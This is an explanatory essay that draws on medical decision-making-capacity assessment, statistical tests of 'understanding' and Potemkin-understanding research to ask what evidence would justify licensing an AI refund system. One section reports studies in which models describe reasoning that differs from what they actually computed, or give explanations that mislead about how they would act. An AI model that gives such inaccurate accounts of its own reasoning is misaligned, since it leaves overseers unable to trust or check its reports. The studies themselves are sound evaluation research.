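For decades, doctors have had to judge whether patients understand enough to make their own medical decisions. A patient's consent or refusal normally counts only if the patient has *decision-making capacity*, also called competence. In *Assessment of Patients' Competence to Consent to Treatment* (2007), the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum describes a 75-year-old woman with diabetes and a gangrenous foot ulcer. Her surgeons recommend amputating the leg below the knee. She refuses, saying that she has lived long enough and wants to die with her body whole. Her doctor of fifteen years has noticed growing confusion and thinks she may be depressed, so someone has to decide whether her refusal is valid.

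Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso developed a widely used way to assess this, based on four abilities that courts look for:

| Ability | What the patient has to do | Something a doctor might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Communicating a choice | Say which option they prefer, without constantly reversing it | Have you decided about the operation? |
| Understanding | Explain the illness, the treatment and its risks, and the alternatives | Can you tell me in your own words what the surgeon told you? |
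| Appreciation | Recognise that these facts apply to them | What do you think will happen if you aren't treated? |
| Reasoning | Compare the options and give reasons | What makes this option better than the other? |

A patient could recite the risks of gangrene perfectly but insist that nothing is wrong with her foot. She would understand the risks but not appreciate that they apply to her. The reasoning test assesses how she reaches her choice, since patients have a right to make choices that others find unreasonable.

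The *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, has a similar list. A person is unable to make a decision if they can't understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate their decision. The relevant information includes the foreseeable consequences of each choice and of not choosing. Remembering the information for a short time can be enough, and a person doesn't count as unable to understand it if they could do so with a suitable explanation, such as one using pictures or simpler words. For the same reason, it may be fair to give a refund system a second attempt at a question it failed because of the wording, but only if the shop can also rephrase customers' messages.

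### How far assessors agree

Doctors left to their own judgement assess capacity poorly. Appelbaum reports a study in which five physicians watched videotaped assessments and rated the patients' competence. Their agreement had a *kappa* of 0.14. Kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is how often assessors agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If two assessors each passed half their patients, they would agree half the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.14 would mean agreeing about 57 per cent of the time. When researchers gave physicians specific legal standards to apply, kappa rose to 0.46, which on the same assumption means about 73 per cent.

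A structured interview called the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment, or MacCAT-T, does better and takes about twenty minutes. The interviewer gives patients information about their own condition and treatment options, then asks questions and scores each of the four abilities. *The MacCAT-T* (1997) tested it on 40 people recently admitted to hospital with schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder and 40 similar people without mental illness. The patients did worse on understanding and reasoning overall, but many did as well as the comparison group, so a diagnosis is a poor substitute for an assessment. The University of Western Ontario's *BioPsychoSocial Assessment Tools for the Elderly* reports how closely three raters' scores matched, on a scale where 1 is perfect: 0.99 for understanding, 0.97 for expressing a choice, 0.91 for reasoning and 0.87 for appreciation.

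Those figures concern scores, and raters who agree on a score can still disagree about whether it is high enough. The MacCAT-T has no pass mark, as *The Greek version of the MacArthur competence assessment tool for treatment* points out. Assessors must combine the scores with everything else they know to reach their own verdict. Agreement also doesn't show that the scores measure the right thing. Appelbaum notes that different instruments pick out different patients as impaired, and that there is no clear standard for checking any of them. A shop is in a better position because it can usually find out later whether a charge was a duplicate.

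### The sliding scale

In 1984 the bioethicist James Drane proposed that the level of ability a patient needs should depend on the decision. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock developed this idea, now called the *sliding scale*. A patient choosing between two similar antibiotics needs little understanding, while one refusing life-saving treatment needs a lot. According to *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?* (Berens and Kim, 2022), Drane wanted assessments to let competent people decide and to protect incompetent people from bad decisions. Buchanan and Brock similarly wanted to balance self-determination against well-being. The standard should rise with the possible harm, because wrongly judging a patient competent becomes worse relative to wrongly judging one incompetent.

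Appelbaum supports the sliding scale and thinks it reflects what courts do. He says the woman with gangrene should meet a relatively high standard because her life is at stake, but that depression and mild confusion don't by themselves disqualify her. Psychiatrists interviewed for *Difficult Capacity Cases* also described raising the bar for riskier decisions. In one case, an assessor found that a woman with anorexia and difficulty swallowing lacked capacity to decide what to eat. A speech and language therapist then established that certain foods were less likely to choke her than people had thought, and a psychiatrist found that she had capacity. The new information was about the food, so her abilities need not have changed.

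Berens and Kim reviewed 41 publications on the subject. In 22, the authors held that the standard itself should rise with risk. Another 12 supported only a more cautious version, in which the standard stays the same but assessors need stronger evidence that a patient meets it. The remaining seven endorsed neither. No author attacked the cautious version, although some doubted that it differs in practice from the first.

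English law makes the distinction harder to apply. Berens and Kim cite a case about refusing treatment in which the court held that "the more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required". But under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, courts must decide whether someone lacks capacity by judging which answer is more likely (the balance of probabilities), and that standard of proof stays the same however serious the decision is.

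Risky decisions are often more complicated, and some critics say this is the only reason they seem to require more ability. But a risky decision can be simple. The trade refunds, for example, involve larger sums but the same questions.

### Fit to accept but not to refuse

The sliding scale implies that a patient might understand enough to accept a safe operation but not enough to refuse it when refusing would be deadly. Culver and Gert (1990), in *The Inadequacy of Incompetence*, think this makes no sense because accepting and refusing a treatment require the same information, so anyone competent to do one must be competent to do the other.

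Culver and Gert describe a severely depressed man who refuses food, fluids and electroconvulsive therapy because he wants to die. He knows that the therapy would probably work and that he will die without food. If his mood lifted slightly and he agreed to treatment, his doctors would go ahead without questioning his competence. If he then refused again, they would overrule him, even though his grasp of the facts had not changed. Culver and Gert agree with overruling him, but they say the honest justification is that his decision is seriously irrational and will kill him, and that calling him incompetent disguises a judgement about the decision as a judgement about the man.

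Defenders of the sliding scale disagree about whether a patient can be competent to accept a treatment but not to refuse it. Buchanan and Brock accept this asymmetry as a consequence of their view, and Brock adds that accepting and refusing involve different reasoning. In *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?*, den Hartogh (2015) rejects the asymmetry but keeps the variable standard. On den Hartogh's account, a patient with authority over a choice has it whichever answer they give, so a patient who is unfit to refuse is also unfit to accept. A choice with a deadly option can still require more ability than a choice without one, but the higher standard applies whether the patient accepts or refuses.

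Douglas (2022), in *A Pragmatic Argument for an Acceptance-Refusal Asymmetry in Competence Requirements*, separates the ability a patient needs, which he calls the true standard, from the test doctors use to judge whether the patient has it. People can choose how hard to make the test, but not the true standard. A harder test wrongly passes fewer patients but wrongly fails more. Doctors usually offer treatments that are good for their patients, so wrongly passing someone who accepts treatment tends to do little harm, while wrongly passing someone who refuses it may deprive them of treatment they need. That justifies a harder test for refusal even if the true standard is the same for both.

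Of these answers, Douglas's applies most easily to the refund desk, because it makes the required level of proof depend on how bad each mistake would be. It also fits an example he discusses from the same debate, in which an acrobat may seem competent to walk a tightrope over a net but not without one. Critics reply that the net makes the acrobat safer but not more competent. Similarly, a £50 limit on refunds lowers the standard the system has to meet without improving its grade.

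Holding an AI system to different standards for different answers raises no puzzle about authority. Unlike a competent patient, the refund system has no right to decide, so the shop can license it to give one answer and not the other. Suppose customers usually write back when the system wrongly turns them down, so that this mistake costs only £20. With the other figures unchanged, the standard for turning a complaint down is 19/25, or 0.76. The system can then refund when it is more than 94 per cent sure of a duplicate, decline when it is less than 24 per cent sure, and refer everything in between.

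The burden of proof also changes. Doctors presume that adults have capacity, because it is a serious wrong to take a decision away from someone who is able to make it. Appelbaum would judge only people at the very bottom of the range of ability incompetent, and advises doctors to assess a patient twice, at different times, before doing so. The shop need not presume that its software is competent, and can withhold the licence until the evidence is good enough.

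The presumption also lets mistakes through. Appelbaum cites a study of 302 medical inpatients which estimated that as many as 48 per cent were incompetent to consent to treatment. The teams caring for them had recognised the incompetence in only about a quarter of these cases. Patients who refuse treatment tend to be assessed, while those who agree often aren't. Similarly, a shop that reviewed only the decisions customers complained about would tend to miss payments made in error, because customers seldom report receiving money they weren't owed.

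## Testing by random questions with a pass mark

The shop would catch more of these unreported errors if it checked the system's decisions on a random sample of past complaints and calculated how far chance might have skewed the result. *Understanding Understanding* (Leyton-Brown and Shoham, 2024) bases a pragmatist definition of understanding on this kind of test.

### The definition

Leyton-Brown and Shoham define a domain as $(Q, \Delta_Q, A, S)$. $Q$ is a set of questions and $\Delta_Q$ gives the probability of drawing each one. Together they make up the scope. $A$ is the set of possible answers, which always includes "I don't know". $S$ is a rule that scores every answer to every question from 0 to 1. They call an answer that scores 0 *ridiculous*.

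A system that gives the answer $\mathrm{ans}(q)$ to question $q$ understands the domain if it meets two conditions:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q \sim \Delta_Q}\,[S(q, \mathrm{ans}(q))] \geq PG \quad \text{and} \quad P_{q \sim \Delta_Q}(S(q, \mathrm{ans}(q)) = 0) \leq RID.$$

The system's average score must reach a pass mark, $PG$, which might be 0.7, and its probability of giving a ridiculous answer must not exceed a tiny limit, $RID$. At the refund desk, a correct decision might score 1 and an understandable mistake, such as refunding a temporary hold, 0.3. A ridiculous decision, such as refunding someone who has never bought anything, would score 0. A system that gives 99 correct answers and one ridiculous answer in every 100 averages 0.99 but still fails, because its 1% rate of ridiculous answers exceeds $RID$.

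The limit is above zero because people who understand a subject also have occasional lapses, and no finite test could show that a system never has one. Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest setting it by deciding how long a run of answers should be free of ridiculous ones. For a 95 per cent chance of 100 answers in a row with no ridiculous ones, $(1 - RID)^{100}$ must equal 0.95, which makes $RID$ about 0.0005, or one in 2,000.

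The score for "I don't know" depends on the question. It might be 0 when the question is what 1 plus 1 equals, but high when the question is whether P equals NP, a famous open problem in computer science. If the shop gave every "I don't know" a score of 0.7 and set the pass mark at 0.7, a system that always said "I don't know" would count as understanding duplicate charges.

### How many questions it takes

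The examiner draws $n$ questions independently and records the average score, $\hat{s}$, and the fraction of ridiculous answers, $\hat{r}$. The true values may differ from these by luck. To work out by how much, Leyton-Brown and Shoham use a function that measures how badly a true value $y$ fits an observed value $x$:

$$d(x, y) = x \ln\frac{x}{y} + (1 - x) \ln\frac{1 - x}{1 - y}.$$

It is zero when $x$ and $y$ are equal and grows as they move apart. Let $\delta$ be the risk of a wrong verdict that the examiner will accept. $U(x, n, \delta)$ is the largest $y$ for which $d(x, y) \leq \ln(1/\delta)/n$, and $L(x, n, \delta)$ is the smallest. As $n$ grows, the two close in on $x$. The rules for reaching a verdict are then:

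| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| The system understands | $L(\hat{s}, n, \delta) \geq PG$ and $U(\hat{r}, n, \delta) \leq RID$ |
| The system does not understand | $U(\hat{s}, n, \delta/2) < PG$ or $L(\hat{r}, n, \delta/2) > RID$ |
| No verdict yet | Anything else |

A negative verdict uses $\delta/2$ because either condition is enough to fail the system, which gives bad luck two chances.

With $\delta$ at 0.05, a system that doesn't meet the definition has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. The share of passing systems that meet the definition can still be far below 95 per cent. If a shop tests a hundred systems and only one meets the definition, up to about five of the others might pass by luck, on average.

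Leyton-Brown and Shoham calculate what an examiner could conclude from tests of different lengths:

| Questions | Lowest plausible average, after scoring 0.9 | Highest plausible ridiculous rate, after none | The same, after three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.811 | 0.0295 | 0.0913 |
| 1,000 | 0.875 | 0.0030 | 0.0094 |
| 10,000 | 0.892 | 0.00030 | 0.00094 |
| 100,000 | 0.898 | 0.00003 | 0.00009 |

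The average is fairly cheap to measure, and they think 1,000 questions are often enough. For ridiculous answers they suggest 10,000.

The figures for a clean test are easy to derive. If the true rate of ridiculous answers is $r$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent questions is $(1 - r)^n$. The highest rate that still has a chance $\delta$ of producing a clean test is therefore

$$r = 1 - \delta^{1/n}.$$

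With $\delta = 0.05$ and 1,000 questions, this is about 0.003, nearly six times the limit. Solving for $n$ gives $n = \ln\delta / \ln(1 - r)$, so showing that the rate is below 0.0005 takes about 5,990 clean answers. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces this reasoning to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Common failures take far fewer clean answers to rule out, and 299 are enough for a rate of 1 per cent.

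So it takes 5,800 clean answers to be confident that the next 100 will be clean. The ratio is about 58 to 1 for any length of run. If the shop handles 1,000 complaints a month and wants a 95 per cent chance of a month without a ridiculous decision, it needs a clean test of 58,000 questions.

Good systems will often give at least one ridiculous answer during the test. A system whose true rate of ridiculous answers is half the limit has only a 22 per cent chance of answering 5,800 questions without one, and a system at a tenth of the limit has a 74 per cent chance. After one ridiculous answer, a system would need about 11,000 questions to pass, and after three, about 18,000. The shop should choose the number of questions in advance, because a system that can keep answering until it passes has more than a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck.

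Testers can mark fewer answers if they make the failure more common, measure it, and work backwards to its original rate. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, studied models whose developers had trained them to avoid a particular failure, such as comparing two passwords in a way that leaks information. They reversed the change that this training had made to the model's word probabilities, and kept going until the failure appeared often. They then calculated its rate in the released model. With about 1,000 marked answers they could estimate rates down to roughly one in 100,000, and 37 of their 41 estimates came within a factor of three of a direct count. But the method needs access to the model before and after the training, and someone has to specify the failure beforehand, whereas ridiculous answers are often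 ones that nobody thought of.

### Marking the answers

Leyton-Brown and Shoham put the cost of human marking at $5 to $50 per answer. At $10 per answer, marking a test of 10,000 questions costs $100,000, and the examiner has to repeat the test whenever the developer retrains the model or the questions change.

The marking must also be extremely accurate. If a marker wrongly calls one good answer in a thousand ridiculous, a perfect system would receive about six undeserved zeros in a test of 5,800 questions, and would have a 0.3 per cent chance of receiving none. The shop can fix this with little extra work by having a second person check every zero. A marker who misses half of the ridiculous answers is a bigger problem, because finding the missed ones means marking every answer again.

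Published tests contain many such errors. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, and found that 16 had an incorrect or unphysical reference answer. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports an expert audit of six physics benchmarks, in which faults in the benchmarks accounted for 63 per cent of the error cases. Leading models did much better once the experts had corrected for these faults and for marking mistakes.

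### Replacing questions with an explanation

Teachers ask students to explain their answers partly because a good explanation shows how they would answer other questions. Leyton-Brown and Shoham use explanations to shorten the test. If a system says it reached its answer by an exact procedure, such as a program or an equation, the examiner can work out what the procedure gives for every question it covers instead of asking the system each one.

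A plausible paragraph doesn't count as proof of understanding. Leyton-Brown and Shoham reproduce a 2023 conversation in which ChatGPT was asked which of two events started first. It answered that one must have started later because it ended earlier, which doesn't follow.

In their example, half the questions in a domain are about multiplication and half are about literature. The system states its procedure for multiplication, and the examiner confirms that it is correct. From then on the examiner asks only about literature. If $p$ is the share of questions that the procedure covers, and $\hat{r}$ and $n$ now refer to literature alone, the condition on ridiculous answers becomes

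$$(1 - p)\, U(\hat{r}, n, \delta) \leq RID.$$

With $p$ at one half, the rate for literature need only be below 0.001, so about 2,900 clean answers are enough instead of 5,800. Estimating the average score can take a quarter as many questions, because halving the uncertainty in an average normally takes four times as many. Explanations make the estimate more precise but don't improve the grade. The system in the example gets 33 per cent of literature questions right, so even with a perfect score in multiplication it averages about 0.67 and misses a pass mark of 0.7.

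The shortcut assumes that the system really used the procedure it states and that it will use it on every question the procedure covers. Leyton-Brown and Shoham recognise that both assumptions are optimistic. If the system abandons its procedure and writes nonsense on even one multiplication in a thousand, that alone adds 0.0005 to the overall rate and uses up the whole limit. To rule this out, the examiner would still have to ask thousands of multiplication questions.

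### Whether models use the reasoning they state

Addition is a convenient test case because everyone knows the method taught in school. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic researchers Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. Yet when asked how it had reached 95, the model described carrying the 1, according to Anthropic's summary of the work, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three other models also add by an unfamiliar method, which treats numbers as points on a spiral. An examiner who believed Claude's explanation would credit it with a method that works on numbers of any length, when it had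 used a different one.

Other evidence is mixed. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) briefly reviews findings that models frequently follow a hint in the question without mentioning it, and may keep writing out their reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. But the reasoning tends to be genuine when the model needs it to get the answer right. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude's working for the square root of 0.64 matched what happened inside it, but when they asked for the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes reported a calculation they could find no trace of.

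A model can also rely on its written steps without following the same procedure internally. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, compared three successive training stages of one small model on long addition. Blocking the model's access to its written notes about carrying disrupted what followed more in the two later versions than in the earliest, so the later versions seem to have relied on the notes. Dalton could also read the carried digits from the network's activations, but swapping one of these digits for its opposite almost never changed the answer in the way the school method predicts. The most successful attempt, on the final version, worked in 12.5 per cent of cases. Dalton acknowledges that the swapping method may be at fault.

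For a licence, it matters less whether an explanation is true in every detail than whether it predicts other answers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this on 18 models. They gave a second model one of the first model's answers, for example on whether a patient had heart disease, and asked it to predict the first model's answer about a slightly different patient. They then repeated this with the first model's explanation included. If accuracy rises from $a$ to $b$, the explanation has provided a share

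$$\frac{b - a}{1 - a}$$

of the possible improvement. This share was between 11 and 37 per cent, so the explanations did contain real information. The models' own explanations were also more useful than ones written by other models, including stronger ones. According to *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), explanations help human readers too, although the size of the benefit depends on how the researchers construct the related questions.

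Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations Mayne and colleagues studied misled every model that tried to use them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. An examiner who accepted the principle would have predicted that it would again not swerve. Misleading explanations are far too common for a test with a limit of one in 2,000.

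The assumption that a system will always use its procedure also looks weak, at least for long procedures. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, gave 15 models complete instructions for simple arithmetic and asked for the final number. The models often failed to carry out the instructions, and average accuracy fell from 63 per cent with 5 steps to 20 per cent with 95. Even a system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, independently, completes 95 steps correctly only 38 per cent of the time. However, the 15 models included some small ones and none of today's strongest, and checking for a duplicate charge takes only a few steps.

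The shop can avoid both assumptions by taking the procedure out of the model. *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* (2026) describes this for multiplication, where the model passes the numbers to an outside program and reports the result. Similarly, ordinary software could match completed payments against purchases the same way every time. The model would still have to work out from a rambling email which purchase the customer means, and the examiner would need to test that with questions.

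### Whose questions, and which customers

The calculation assumes that future questions come from the same distribution as the test. Leyton-Brown and Shoham take that distribution as given, but whoever chooses it has a lot of power over the result. A company selling the refund system could fill the test with ordinary complaints and leave out temporary holds. It could also ask mostly for definitions, which would inflate the score of any system that can define a concept but can't apply it. Even an honest examiner may omit questions that seem too obvious to ask, a danger Leyton-Brown and Shoham mention. Drawing the test questions from the shop's real complaints avoids most of these problems.

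The mix of real complaints changes, though. Suppose the system gives a ridiculous answer to one in 50 complaints about temporary holds and to no other complaints. If holds make up 2 per cent of complaints, its rate of ridiculous answers is 0.0004, which meets the limit. If a bank changes its practice and holds rise to 30 per cent, the rate becomes 0.006, twelve times the limit, although the system hasn't changed.

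If the system treats each kind of complaint as before, and no kind becomes more than $k$ times as common as it was in the test, the ridiculous rate can rise at most $k$-fold. To guard against a fifteenfold rise in holds, a shop could divide its limit by fifteen, but it would need about 88,000 clean answers. For kinds of complaint that never appeared in the test, such as those about instalments, there is no $k$, so the result gives no guarantee. Fraudsters are also a problem because they don't send complaints at random, and one who finds a message that triggers a ridiculous refund will send it again.

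Such changes affect real models. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) reports that a model tends to perform worse after release the more users' requests differ from its training examples. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) adds that users' phrasing can cause errors in a system that did well on a standard benchmark. Leyton-Brown and Shoham therefore want the scope to include natural rewordings of every question.

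In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured how well a test on real requests predicts rare failures. They had a new model write the next reply in conversations between ChatGPT users and an earlier model, counted various kinds of misbehaviour, and counted again after the new model's release. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the true rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases of one misbehaviour per 100,000 replies, when the true rate was 35.2. That true rate, about 0.00035 per reply, is close to the limit at the refund desk, so errors of this size could easily reverse a verdict.

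Williams and colleagues attribute the largest errors mostly to differences between the test set-up and the live product, including the tools available to the model, rather than to changes in what users asked. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold with an identical set-up. The shop should therefore test the system with its real refund tool and payment records. It would need about 29,000 clean answers to allow for a forecast that is five times too low.

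### How bad is a ridiculous answer?

Every ridiculous answer scores 0, whether the system tells a customer that April has 31 days or sends £5,000 to a stranger. Two systems could each give four ridiculous answers to 10,000 complaints, but the shop might only have to apologise for one system's answers and lose £20,000 through the other's. Leyton-Brown and Shoham chose a single score for simplicity, and say in a footnote that the test could easily count a range of very low scores as ridiculous. Those scores would record how ridiculous each answer was, but the test would still count them all equally.

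Setting a separate limit for each kind of harm would help. If the shop will accept an average loss of 2p per complaint from each kind, its limit for £50 mistakes is 0.0004 and its limit for £5,000 mistakes is 0.000004. Showing that a system meets the stricter limit takes about 750,000 answers with no such mistake, so for the most expensive mistakes, capping refunds is far more practical than testing.

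The absurdity of a mistake is also a poor guide to its cost. It is understandable to refund a temporary hold by mistake and ridiculous to refund someone who never bought anything, but the shop may lose the same £95 each time. Under the definition, the system could make the understandable mistake hundreds of times and still pass. A scoring rule based on costs, like the shop's earlier standard for issuing refunds, would treat the two mistakes alike.

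### The 2024 verdict

In 2024, Leyton-Brown and Shoham concluded that language models couldn't be said to understand any nontrivial domain. The models could name capital cities, but their answers in larger or harder domains were unreliable and sometimes ridiculous.

Models have improved greatly since then. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites a gold-medal performance at the world finals of the ICPC, a university programming contest, and computer-checked progress, made with AI's help, on the famous Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. The makers of SimpleBench, a set of trick questions, have crossed out their claim that ordinary people outperform every model. In many domains the best models would now easily clear a pass mark of 0.7.

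It is harder to say whether they meet the limit on ridiculous answers. Kelly and colleagues collected 544 questions that people find easy, on topics where a wrong answer from a leading model would seem absurd. The five best models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single attempt, so they gave absurd answers to 2 to 4 per cent. But every question in the test was one that at least one model had already failed, so we can infer little from these percentages about how often the models would fail on a random sample. If a model fails 3 per cent of such questions, those failures alone would put it over a limit of 0.0005 in any domain where such questions make up more than about 1.7 per cent of the total.

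The 2024 verdict is therefore out of date as a general claim, but to establish the opposite claim, someone would have to draw thousands of questions at random from a domain and mark the answers. This is easier for duplicate charges than for physics, because the shop has the complaints on file and usually knows by now which charges were duplicates.

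## Whether a few questions can stand for a whole concept

A manager might test whether a new employee understands duplicate charges by asking for a definition and posing two or three awkward cases, rather than asking 5,990 questions. If the answers were good, the manager might then trust the employee with the rest. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why this works for people and argues that it doesn't for language models.

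### Why short exams work for people

They treat a concept as a rule for sorting cases. Let $\mathcal{X}$ be the set of everything relevant to the concept, such as every complaint that might involve a duplicate charge. An *interpretation* is a function $f: \mathcal{X} \to \{0,1\}$ that labels each case valid (1) or invalid (0). One interpretation, $f^*$, is correct, and anyone with a different one misunderstands the concept.

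There are vastly many ways to misunderstand a concept, but people use only a few of them. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, when the middle line should have seven, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a single example exposes the mistake. Let $\mathcal{F}_h$ be the set of interpretations that people actually have. A *keystone* is a set of questions $S$, with none to spare, such that

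$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad \Rightarrow \quad f = f^*.$$

In words, only a person who understands the concept gets all of $S$ right. Suppose people misunderstand duplicate charges in just three ways:

| Interpretation of "duplicate" | Two lamps bought separately | Payment and temporary hold | One order charged twice, at different exchange rates | Monthly subscription |
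|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | No | No | Yes | No |
| Any two equal amounts | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Any two lines for one order | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Any two payments on one day | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| *A program that always says no* | No | No | No | No |

The questions about the lamps and the hold together form a keystone, because anyone who makes one of the three human mistakes will get at least one of them wrong. A person who answers both correctly doesn't need to answer the other two questions.

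The program in the last row also passes, although it would never refund anyone. No person thinks duplicates never happen, so the examiner had no reason to test for that mistake. Adding the exchange-rate case would catch this program, but not one that went wrong only on subscriptions. A question that a system gets wrong after passing the keystone is a *potemkin*, named after the Potemkin villages, which were façades that looked like real villages.

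Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that keystones for people are valid tests of models if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do. A slightly weaker condition is enough. Every misunderstanding a model could have must give a wrong answer to at least one question in the keystone. But if a model could misunderstand a concept in any way at all, no short exam would work, because for each question the examiner left out, some interpretation would be wrong about that question alone. The four cases in the table allow 15 wrong interpretations, and only a keystone containing all four cases rules out every one.

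### Defining a concept and then using it

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, for potemkins on 32 concepts. Twelve were literary techniques, nine came from game theory, and eleven were psychological biases such as the sunk cost fallacy (carrying on with something because of what you have already put into it). The keystone for each concept was a definition. The researchers themselves marked the models' definitions and judged 94.2 per cent correct.

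Three tasks then tested whether each model could use the concepts it had correctly defined. In the classification task, the model said whether an example was an instance of the concept. In the generation task, it wrote an example that met extra conditions, such as being about friendship and including the word "gravity". In the editing task, it changed an example so that it became an instance or stopped being one, for instance by filling a gap in a haiku.

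GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it used "soft" to end the third line, which had to rhyme with "out". It correctly said no when asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft".

| Task | Potemkin rate, as published | Answers that were wrong | Best and worst models |
|---|---|---|---|
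| Classifying | 0.55 | about 27% | 24% and 33% |
| Generating | 0.40 | 40% | 23% and 62% |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40% | 29% and 52% |

The published classification figure is double the error rate. A model that guesses gets half of the yes-or-no questions wrong, so the researchers multiplied by two to give guessing a score of 1. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that doubling makes the numbers look bigger, which is fair. But its corrected table also halves the figures for generating and editing, which the researchers did not double.

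The averages hide large differences between fields. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed every generation task in game theory but only about one in six in literature. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes when generating examples of psychological biases, yet misclassified 31 per cent of them. Some of those misclassifications may not be misunderstandings. The examples were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and the correct answer was the majority view of three psychologists. A post on which the psychologists split two to one is a weak test of whether a model understands the bias.

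### Adding questions to the keystone

A definition alone may be a poor keystone even for people. Most teachers would want to see a student use the quadratic formula a few times before concluding that the student understood it. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore simulated stricter keystones, which required a correct definition and up to four correct classifications. They then measured how often a model that passed answered ten more classification questions correctly. The figure was 0.19 with the definition alone and 0.40 with four classifications added.

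They call this a modest gain, but answering ten questions in a row correctly is demanding. If a system's mistakes are independent, a score of 0.19 corresponds to getting each question right about 85 per cent of the time, and a score of 0.40 to about 91 per cent. The extra questions did select better performers, but they fell far short of the standard for a keystone, which is that anyone who passes needs no further questions.

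### Checking a model against itself

A model that fails in this way could have a stable but mistaken version of the concept, or no single version at all. An examiner can find a stable mistake and add it to the keystone, as with the haiku. But if the model's answers conflict with each other, there is no one function $f$ to test.

Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models, the original seven plus two more from OpenAI, to write five genuine and five false examples of each concept. In a separate conversation, they asked the same model whether each example was genuine. The answer did not match the kind of example the model had been asked to write about 11 per cent of the time, which gives an overall incoherence score of 0.22 because the score is again doubled. The mismatch rate was 32 per cent for GPT-4o and less than 2 per cent for o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering.

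They also devised an automatic test that works for any subject. After a model correctly answers a question from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, it writes five related questions, answers them, and writes a subtly wrong version of each answer. It then grades both versions without being told which is which. In one case, the question was how two people are related if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. The model correctly answered "third cousins", then marked that answer wrong.

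The score on this test was 0.62, or 31 per cent after undoing the doubling. Mancoridis and colleagues describe it as a lower bound on the rate of potemkins. A model that rejects its own answer has made a mistake, either in the answer or in the rejection, but the test misses the mistake when a model accepts its own bad answer. Such misses may be common. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) had models solve problems under unfamiliar laws of physics, such as force equalling mass times velocity, and then review their own work. When the work contained a failure, the models missed it at least two-thirds of the time, although there were only 30 such trials.

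The argument for a lower bound has a gap, though. A model that tries to spoil an answer may accidentally leave it correct, and then lose a mark for correctly accepting it. The instructions also required models to reject any answer whose reasoning wasn't completely correct, so a strict model could reject a right answer because its explanation was clumsy. A question the model wrote itself may also be ambiguous. All of these count as potemkins, but they can happen even when the model understands the concept. And a model that accepted every answer would score 1, the same as guessing, however well it understood the subject.

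The two tests also rank the models very differently:

| Model | Disagreed with its own examples | Wrongly marked its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2% | 25% |
| o3-mini | 2% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5% | 43% |

Of the nine models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best on the automatic test and the second worst at recognising its own examples. The correlation between the two rankings is about −0.36. With so few models, that could easily be chance, but two good measures of how badly a model misunderstands concepts ought to agree. A shop choosing a model for its refund system would pick a different one depending on which test it used.

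### Whether people fail this way too

Mancoridis and colleagues say that no human would give GPT-4o's combination of answers about rhyme. They didn't give the tasks to people, relying instead on examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make. The LessWrong critique objects that students memorise definitions all the time without being able to apply them, though it says people would probably still do better than the models.

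The missing comparison matters most for the hardest tasks. One game theory task was to build a table of payoffs with three options for each player, no repeated numbers and an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where neither player could do better without the other doing worse. A student who understands Pareto optimality could still make a mistake while building such a table. Under the formal definition, a single mistake means that $f \neq f^*$, so the student would have potemkin understanding. Leyton-Brown and Shoham's test, by contrast, allows for occasional lapses.

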